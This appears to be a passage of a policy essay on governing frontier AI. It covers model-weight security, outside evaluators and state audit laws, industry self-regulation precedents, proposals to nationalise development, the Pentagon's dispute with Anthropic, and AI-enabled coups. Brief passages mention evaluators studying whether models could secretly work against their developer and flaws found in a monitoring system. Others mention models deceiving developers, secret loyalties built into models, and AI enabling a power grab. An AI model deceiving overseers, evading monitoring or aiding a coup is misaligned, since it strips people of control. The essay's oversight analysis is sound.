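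In 2020, Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds, a private company. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The government's monitoring missed the attack. FireEye, a private security company, discovered it while investigating a breach of its own systems, roughly nine months after the infected updates began circulating.

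Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies by December 2024, according to the White House. The hackers reached systems that the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. They also spent about nine months inside the network of one state's Army National Guard.

The OPM breach counts most clearly against the government, because ordinary care would have made it much harder and OPM had ignored its own inspector. The NSA cases are worrying because the agency has some of the best defenders in the world and still lost the tools it most needed to protect. SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon are better evidence of how strong the attackers are, since both mostly came through private companies and would have seriously tested any AI developer.

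The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the government, which holds more secrets than any company and attracts stronger attackers. Congress and inspectors general often make its failures public, whereas a company may be able to keep a break-in quiet. Nobody outside the NSA knows how many attacks it has stopped. Even so, the government's record is a good reason not to assume that weights become safe when an agency takes custody of them. It is a much weaker argument against letting NSA specialists advise a company or test its defences.

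### Three ways to divide the work

The government could advise companies, set rules for them or run the facilities itself.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Cost to research speed | Cost to openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies run security and the government advises | Engineers can act within hours | Low, because companies choose what to adopt | Low |
| Law sets standards and inspectors test them | Domestic rivals carry the same burden | Moderate, and high near level 5 | Moderate, because fewer people may see the weights |
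| The government runs the facilities | Guards, vetting and intelligence come from one source | High | High, because outsiders and foreign researchers may lose access |

The government could most easily start by advising companies. Rosen wants it to share classified threat assessments and its security experts with them, which would need little new law. But a well-advised company may still decide that protection isn't worth the trade-offs. Isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and giving fewer employees access all slow the work of improving models, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). Transformer argues that competitive pressure makes companies neglect such measures by default.

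Mandatory standards would deal with that pressure, at least between companies in the same country. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* (Borak, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic would rather have industry lead on standards, with government oversight. Their engineers should help write the technical details, but a company that can veto a requirement because it slows research will tend to veto the ones that matter most.

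RAND also studied how other dangerous or sensitive industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, enforce security. It concluded that an effective system needs capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and the power to enforce it. OPM had requirements and an inspector, but the inspector could not make it switch anything off. American health-care companies have had security rules for decades, yet in 2024 criminals stole data on about 190 million people from Change Healthcare, a payments company, after entering through a portal that required only a password.

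A law passed today could not require level 5 security immediately. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims for 2028 or 2029, starting with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to prepare. Gladstone warned that companies might be unable to upgrade dozens of data centres after building them. Legislators therefore need to settle the physical requirements soon, even if they leave the software rules for later.

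A government-run facility could probably provide the strongest protection, but mainly through restrictions that make the work harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a level 5 building for running finished models, with one-way data links and hardware and software kept as simple as possible. Its drawbacks include limited connections to the outside and software that operators can't freely change. These limits may be tolerable for a finished model, but they would be much harder on researchers who rewrite their code every day. The researchers would face the same delays whether the government or a company owned the building.

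Insiders can steal secrets from government projects too. The US Army guarded the Los Alamos laboratory during the Second World War, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, passed details of the atomic bomb to the Soviet Union.

Secrecy would do even more harm if officials tried to protect research ideas as well as weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that some ideas can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. To stop this, a laboratory would have to restrict what colleagues tell each other and what they publish. Safety researchers elsewhere would learn less, and outside evaluators would find it harder to check the laboratory's work.

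Mandatory standards look like the best of the three options for now. Companies would do the daily work, while the government would supply intelligence and vet the few people with access to the model weights. Inspections should include mock attacks as well as paperwork. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a trained team stage one at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years. At an AI company, NSA hackers could try to steal a file of random numbers as large as a real model. If they succeeded, everyone would understand that a real model could be stolen too.

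## Can independent private bodies check the companies?

A legislature can require developers to let private experts inspect them, and leave the state to punish any company that refuses, lies or breaks the rules. Private accountants already check the published accounts of listed companies on similar terms. The arrangement appeals to people who doubt both the companies' own assurances and the government's ability to hire enough engineers.

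People often use "auditor" for four kinds of body. An evaluator tests models or investigates incidents. An auditor in the strict sense checks whether a company has followed written rules. A licensed verifier is an auditor that the state has approved as competent. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government regulator.

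| Body | Who pays | Who chooses it | What it may see | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, such as METR | Donors or the developer | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | No |
| Auditor under Illinois law | The developer | The developer | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | No |
| Licensed verifier under California law | Usually the developer | The developer, from a list the state approves | Whatever the contract allows | No |
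| Self-regulatory organisation, such as the one for US stockbrokers | Its members | Nobody, because the law makes firms join | Members' records | It can suspend a firm, but AI has no such body yet |

Evaluators, auditors and verifiers can report that a model is dangerous, but the developer can still release it. Their findings matter only if customers, investors, courts or a regulator act on them.

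### How independent is METR?

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, although Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free access to their models. Its *Updates* reports that donors committed about $71 million to METR in the six months to August 2026. That is seven times CAISI's yearly budget, though the donors may spread it over several years.

The field is so small that almost everyone qualified to check a developer has some connection to one. Redwood Research, a non-profit, has relied heavily on grants from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

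METR has still been willing to criticize the companies publicly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, and concluded that the company's report did not adequately support it. But a month later, METR (2026) disclosed in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR's judgement looks fairly independent, but its freedom to publish depends on each contract.

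Access has improved, at least for METR. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let it examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Testers who see a model only before its launch often have little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, according to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

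### Have the companies let evaluators in?

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with roughly an employee's access, so it can follow a model's training and question the staff who make decisions. Dario Amodei promised on 12 September 2026 to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By late November, Anthropic had largely kept its promise with one evaluator, while OpenAI had delivered something much narrower.

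Anthropic's first choice was not encouraging. It named Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, and will itself pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

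The arrangement with METR is better. Six METR employees have offices and equipment at Anthropic and can see about as much as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

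METR's report in November tested these terms. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. But Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, as Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, though readers at least know that these findings are missing. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was free to say publicly that she thought the report showed Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own scaling policy, but only Anthropic could act on that conclusion.

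OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a broader second study |
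| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These are useful studies by capable people, and OpenAI wasn't legally required to allow them. But none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, and the evaluators can't read its internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

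This is still more freedom than OpenAI gave METR and Redwood in the summer. Each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring system for three weeks, always with an escort. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings and the public got a broad summary. The two groups couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

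Employees also have to feel safe talking to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees less open with evaluators.

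### What Illinois and California require

Legislators, rather than the companies, can set some of these terms. Illinois is the only state that requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The governor signed the bill, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, after the House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

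The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the Senate, requires a developer to hire an auditor every year if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and trains models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted documents, but the developer can make auditors read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

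The auditor checks whether the developer has obeyed the law and the safety framework that the developer itself wrote. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, an auditor would have had to check the company against the weaker policy. The law does require a company to publish its reasons for a material change to its framework within 30 days, and a company can be fined for breaking its framework. The maximum fines are the same as New York's, so bad publicity would probably matter more to a large developer.

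California has done nearly the opposite. On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors without making any developer hire one. Under SB 813, a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". A verifier can charge market rates but can't accept a fee that depends on its verdict or be controlled by the company it assesses. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use a verifier to develop or release a model. The office of Sen. McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

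The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, auditors must register before selling or carrying out an audit of a company's compliance with California's AI laws. The law also bars them from work where a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That would be a serious obstacle for a firm with ties like Accenture's. But legislators weakened the bill. An earlier version banned auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, whereas the final one bans them from seeking or accepting a job there only during the audit.

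The two states' laws would work better together. Illinois requires developers to buy an audit but has no licensing system for auditors, while California will have approved auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire them.

### Nguyen's plan for an industry body

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, expects the federal government to encourage an industry body instead. The White House Accord invites its signatories to meet regularly and set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, published in October 2026, Nguyen predicts that Jay Clayton will let these companies form a self-regulatory organisation. Clayton knows the model well because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the equivalent body for stockbrokers.

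Nguyen thinks that self-regulation can work, but that nobody will trust six companies to define safety, choose the measurements and judge their own results. He proposes that a national laboratory or similar federally funded centre raise the security agencies' concerns, such as whether a model can produce classified insights. Civil-society groups would nominate an organisation to speak for them on issues such as child safety and privacy. Government laboratories, public-interest groups, and hospitals and banks that use frontier models could join the industry body as a separate class of member. If the companies rejected their advice, these members could object publicly or appeal to an overseer chosen by the Super Intelligence Force. Nguyen also wants the Force and the industry body to agree on how companies report major incidents, and he wants a forum where allies such as UK AISI can comment.

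This would make it harder for the six companies to agree privately on something that suits them. But in Nguyen's plan the additional members only advise, and he expects the Force's guidance to be voluntary. He leaves open whether the government will need new powers to enforce the body's rules. Without those powers, a developer that disliked a standard could leave the body.

### Four precedents

American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, within months of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its teams, which include engineers borrowed from other plants, inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and shows the grades to the chief executives of its member companies, but not to the public. A poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

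INPO needed the government's help with its most stubborn member. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect, before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives soon left. American reactors ran at about 56% of their capacity in 1980 and 88% in 2000, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. INPO probably deserves only part of the credit, since the Commission also tightened its rules. INPO and the Commission both missed the corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

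The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has more formal power. Most American brokerages that deal with the public have to join it. FINRA examines their records and can fine them or ban individual brokers. The SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. FINRA routinely disciplines ordinary misconduct, but it and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his enormous fraud. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite having received detailed warnings.

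Credit-rating agencies did far worse before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate bundles of mortgages, and an agency often earned its full fee only if the bank used its rating. A bank that disliked one agency's opinion could go to another. If each of four agencies independently has a 30% chance of approving a bad product, a bank that can ask all four has about a 76% chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of getting at least one approval. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

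The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, under managers who also worked for Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported what they saw as undue pressure. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of one faulty sensor, and Boeing did not properly explain to the FAA how powerful the software had become. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Congress later gave the FAA power to approve the individual employees who do this work on its behalf.

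| Checker | Would other companies pay for one company's failure? | Could a regulator overrule the checker? | Did the checker's income depend on its verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Yes, all reactor owners contribute after a very costly accident | Yes | No |
| FINRA | Partly, through a fund for customers of failed brokerages | Yes | No |
| Credit-rating agencies | No | Barely | Yes |
| Boeing's certifiers | No | Yes, but the FAA knew too little | Indirectly, since Boeing employed them |

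Four cases are too few to prove what makes private checking work, but the pattern is plausible. The Boeing case shows that a regulator has to understand the product and have authority over it. It also shows that the prospect of large losses may not be enough to make a company careful, since the crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion.

The new AI laws ban audit fees that depend on the result, which addresses the most blatant conflict of interest at the rating agencies. But an auditor that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to be lenient, and Illinois lets developers change auditors freely. A state could fix this by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

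Shared liability is the hardest part to copy. If a law made six developers split a $12 billion loss equally, five careful companies would each pay $2 billion for the sixth's mistake, so they would want it inspected. But the careless company would pay only a sixth of the damage it caused, so it would also need to pay higher premiums or a penalty. Nuclear utilities could share safety lessons easily because most were regional monopolies in 1979, but AI developers compete for the same customers and may see a rival's engineer on an inspection team as a spy.

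### Can auditors know enough, and what should an audit buy?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", comparing METR's team with the large groups of examiners inside big banks (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). He is right that six people will miss a lot. The California Chamber of Commerce also objected to AB 1405, arguing that a register is premature when nobody has agreed on standards for a good AI audit, according to Citizen Portal.

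Much of an audit needs more common skills, though. An ordinary security auditor can check whether two people approved each request for access to the weights. Judging whether a model has a dangerous ability does require one of the few experts who understand models well. If a dozen developers needed 20 auditors each, they would need 240 in total. Finding that many by 2028 seems achievable if developers don't hire them all first. California's law also requires the state to bring competing companies' engineers and safety experts together to work out standards.

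Access is a more serious weakness, because a company can steer an evaluator away from whatever it would rather hide. A legal right to see documents helps, as in Illinois, but an auditor can only ask for documents it knows exist. Whistleblowers can help auditors learn of them, and the Illinois law forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations. Companies also have a legitimate worry that an evaluator could carry secrets to a rival. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having evaluators work on the developer's equipment reduces this risk without giving the developer control over their conclusions.

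Companies may also want an audit mainly as protection from lawsuits. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* says that an earlier version of SB 813 could have given this protection to developers of certified models. A company that wants such protection will look for the easiest auditor, much as banks looked for the easiest rating, although supporters can reasonably say that few companies will volunteer for a demanding audit if they get nothing in return. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a careful developer can show a court that it had its systems checked, and the victim can still argue that the auditor missed something obvious.

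## Should the state take over frontier AI development?

Outside audits leave companies in charge of building frontier AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks no company should be in charge of superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. In *Situational Awareness*, he predicts a government effort, which he calls "The Project", and argues that it is the only sane option.

### The argument for "The Project"

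Aschenbrenner's first premise is that superintelligence will be a decisive weapon. He expects it to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. For example, it might hack far better than any person, or control stealthy drones that destroy a country's nuclear forces before the country can use them. He therefore thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war.

Aschenbrenner adds that a start-up can't keep such a weapon from foreign spies, and he doesn't want executives to command it. He thinks a chief executive with superintelligence could plausibly overthrow the US government without help from employees, because AI would have replaced most of them. The US military could seize power today, but elections, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders restrain it. He trusts these checks because they have lasted for centuries, whereas AI companies' special governance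 rules "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within a week.

His last premise is that regulation is too slow. He imagines leaders who must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety results look ambiguous, just as spies report that China has stolen the current model. He compares this to fighting a war and concludes that only a government chain of command could handle it.

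Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would cope with superintelligence, and he allows that perhaps nobody could. But he thinks leaving it to start-ups is closer to "praying for the best" than people realise.

These premises don't justify a takeover on their own. The government can require better security without owning the company. Congress can limit what a chief executive may order, and it can define emergency powers before a crisis. A takeover is necessary only if these smaller measures would fail, and Aschenbrenner gives little reason to think they would, apart from the lack of time. That is a serious reason if superintelligence is two years away, but not if it is ten.

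His best safety argument is that a merged project could spend part of its lead on safety without having to trust domestic rivals. Separate companies find this hard because one rival that keeps racing can undermine a pause for all of them.

### What a takeover would require

Aschenbrenner is open to arrangements other than nationalisation. He thinks the government's relationship with AI companies might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing, or that cloud companies, developers and the government might form a joint venture. These arrangements need very different legal powers.

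| Form | What changes | Legal basis in the US | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full nationalisation | The government owns the developers and employs their staff | An act of Congress, with fair payment to the owners | The price |
| Joint venture | Companies pool staff and computers in a government-led project | The companies' consent, money from Congress and protection from antitrust law | Rivals have to agree |
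| Defence contracting | Companies build models to the government's order | Ordinary purchasing law and money from Congress | A company can refuse |
| Emergency direction | Companies stay private but must follow certain orders | The Defense Production Act or a new law | Courts may not accept such a wide use of the act |

A president can't simply seize a company. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman took over the steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. The government would also have to pay for any company it took. A CNBC interviewer put Anthropic's value at almost $2 trillion when it went public, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). At that price, buying this one developer would cost nearly three times what Congress approved to rescue the banks in 2008.

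Some people want nationalisation mainly for reasons other than beating China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. Others want the government to have a veto without full ownership. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, mentions golden shares, which would let the government block decisions that threaten public safety. The US government obtained a golden share in US Steel in 2025, as a condition of the company's sale to a Japanese rival.

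The most likely shortcut is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies put government orders first when national defence requires it. Presidents have also used it for baby formula and hurricane relief, and in 2023 to make AI developers share safety test results, according to WTOP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026). The act also provides for voluntary agreements with industry, which would suit a joint venture because they can give companies a defence against antitrust claims. Most of the act's powers expire unless Congress renews them.

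The act might even allow something close to nationalisation. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that it lets the president control the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities. If the government claimed most of the computing power for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper notes that lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

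The government could also pressure a developer's suppliers. Anthropic, for example, rents all the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. An order to SpaceX could cut off Anthropic's access to those chips without any direct action against Anthropic.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's attempt in 2026 to force Anthropic to meet its demands is the best available evidence of how the government and AI developers behave when they disagree. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. That September, it demanded the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply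 chain label*.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. that Friday to drop those two as well. Copp and Duncan report in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff* that the company risked losing a $200 million contract. Officials also threatened to declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally used for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or to force it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act.

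The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that Claude is too risky for the military and the other that it is too useful to give up. Griffing's *Hegseth Reportedly Gives Anthropic Ultimatum* quotes a Pentagon official who told Axios that "we need them and we need them now". Joel Dodge, a lawyer who studies industrial policy, told the Associated Press that no government had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service or force it to make a product it considered unsafe.

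The Pentagon said it had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It also had a reasonable principle on its side, since voters elect the government, not Anthropic. But Congress had written no specific rules for such uses of AI, so "lawful" could cover a great deal. The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthropic ultimatum on guardrails* (2026) quotes Lawfare's complaint that "bilateral haggling" between a defence secretary and a start-up's chief executive was setting the terms.

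Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 4 March Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. CNBC reported that the military still used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts, and the results conflicted. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it. She permanently blocked one designation and the order to all federal agencies, but left the military free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The same court had temporarily blocked the measures in March (Gellis and Masnick, *supply chain risk*, 2026).

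On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but said the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, while other federal agencies may still buy it. The dissenting judge wrote that the law was not aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

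On 18 November, the administration asked the full D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the full court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The company and the Pentagon remain in dispute, and on 20 November the defence official Emil Michael said Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. Michael is also building the government's warning system for AI incidents, so Anthropic would have to confide in an official who is publicly attacking it.

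The September ruling could also discourage safety work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) says the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory update it. The court also cited tasks that Claude had supposedly refused, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If refusals can get a supplier blacklisted, companies that want military contracts have a reason to train their models to refuse less often. The ruling came out of a specific contract dispute, so other courts may read it more narrowly.

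Both sides behaved much as their critics would expect. Officials used whichever law would hurt Anthropic most, and Anthropic, a private company, told an elected government how it could use a product the military already depended on. But both sides had alternatives. Anthropic could go to court, and it kept enough customers to go public that November. The Pentagon was already negotiating with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic refuses Pentagon demand to loosen military AI restrictions*.

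In a single state project, there would be no company that could refuse the government and no contract to dispute in court. Individual employees would have to object instead, probably in secret and at the risk of their jobs. Relying on a few employees' consciences to prevent the uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, is also worrying because both would be very useful to a leader who wanted to hold on to power illegally.

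### Could someone use the project to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a non-profit that studies the arrival of advanced AI, examine this danger in detail in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep working, and enough refusals can stop a coup. AI could replace many of these people. A leader might staff the army and the government with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone might also build a secret loyalty into models that everyone else trusts, or keep the best hacking and planning abilities for a small group.

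This weakens Aschenbrenner's argument from history. The checks on the US military have worked for so long partly because the military is made up of people, who can refuse orders. He does want new protections, including a role for Congress and perhaps Senate confirmation of the project's key officials. These would help, but senators can't easily supervise a secret project if they don't understand the models.

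A single project would almost automatically give its leaders exclusive access to frontier AI. With several developers, a rival's models could help to detect or resist a plot to seize power, but more people might attempt one. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of producing a serious attempt. The chance of at least one attempt is then about 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with 2% for a single project with the same risk. Having five developers is therefore safer only if rivals cut an attempt's chance of success to about a fifth or less of what it would be without them.

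These figures are invented, and a state project would probably not carry the same risk as a company. The project's leaders would already control the police and the army, although voters could remove them. The calculation mainly shows that having several developers is not enough protection if their models can't check one another.

The nuclear chain of command that Aschenbrenner admires lets an American president order a launch alone. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with this, and that some other nuclear powers require more than one person to decide. She sees a similar danger in letting individual chief executives decide when to release powerful models. Putting the White House in charge of superintelligence would solve that problem only if the president had to share the decision.

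### China and the Manhattan Project

A government project might also intensify the race with China. In an earlier Forethought article, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging Western projects would end the race between Western companies but might worsen the one with China, which would have more reason to see American AI as a military threat. They are unsure whether a merged project would be harder to steal from, because it could afford better security but would also attract more spies. They tentatively oppose a merger, mostly because it would concentrate power.

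Keeping the project secret might not prevent this. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. Today, Chinese researchers would quickly notice if several hundred well-known AI scientists stopped publishing.

Aschenbrenner thinks the race will happen anyway. He would offer other countries a share of superintelligence's peaceful benefits if they gave up their own projects and accepted safety rules. China might accept if it trusted the offer, but it would have to rely on a rival that had just put its best AI under military protection.

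Companies sell frontier models to the public, and much of the danger comes from what users then do with them. This makes frontier AI different from the atomic bomb, which was only ever a weapon and which only governments wanted. American officials still like to compare the two. Gibbons recalls that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, and that in 2025 the energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

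An army can also depend on a general-purpose technology it doesn't own. Modern weapons need electricity and computers, but governments leave most of both industries in private hands and keep only the last, specialised steps secret. AI may work the same way if a model needs a lot of extra software and secret data before it is useful in war. Aschenbrenner's comparison fits better if the model itself can do the fighting and planning. The comparison also fits in one practical respect, because large clusters of AI chips, like uranium enrichment plants, are expensive, hard to hide and possible for a government to control.

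The original Manhattan Project relied heavily on private organisations. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford for a fee of one dollar above its costs, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. Aschenbrenner thinks his proposed AI project would be even more private, because companies could own AI systems but are not allowed to own nuclear weapons.

Comparing AI to the bomb also affects which experts officials listen to and which risks they study. Officials who see AI as a weapon will prioritize building it before the enemy does, and they can easily justify keeping safety problems secret. They would treat a spy stealing a model as a disaster but might dismiss a model deceiving its own developers as a technical detail. Aschenbrenner takes both dangers seriously, but a government that adopts his project may neglect the second.

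### Would safeguards be enough?

Drawing partly on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safeguards meant to make AI development safer if the government centralises it. She takes no position on whether the government should do so.

Several of them deal with competence. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever training grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A similar system would have been useful at OpenAI in 2026, where one team's warnings didn't reach the people who needed them.

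Junior staff and leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and the teams would have to show that each new stage was safe before starting it. A separate division would follow foreign projects and prepare for diplomacy, while another group developed ways to verify an international agreement. These measures would make it easier to slow down if China agreed to do the same, but they couldn't force China to agree.

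The Manhattan Project suggests that a pause rule needs to be binding. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for the project. By late 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one, yet the work continued. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for that reason.

The proposed board addresses the concentration of power most directly. Congress would authorize it to approve or reject the training of new models, and its members would have to understand AI well enough to judge the risks. Researchers could also dissent anonymously through a representative and would have stronger whistleblower protection.

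But a board can restrain a president only if he can't replace its members when they disagree with him. The White House quickly removed a director of CAISI in 2026, even though CAISI had no power to block anything. A board that could stop the government's most important military project would face far more pressure. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the project prepare for an "internal power grab", but the people making that plan would work inside the project.

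The safeguards therefore answer the objection about competence fairly well, but the one about power only partly. Forethought's researchers suggest sharing the strongest capabilities among several institutions, so that no small group has sole access to them. A court or congressional committee with its own trusted model and experts would be much harder to fool. Congress would have to set this up before the project began, because a project that already had superintelligence would have little reason to accept new supervisors.

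### Is the forecast coming true?

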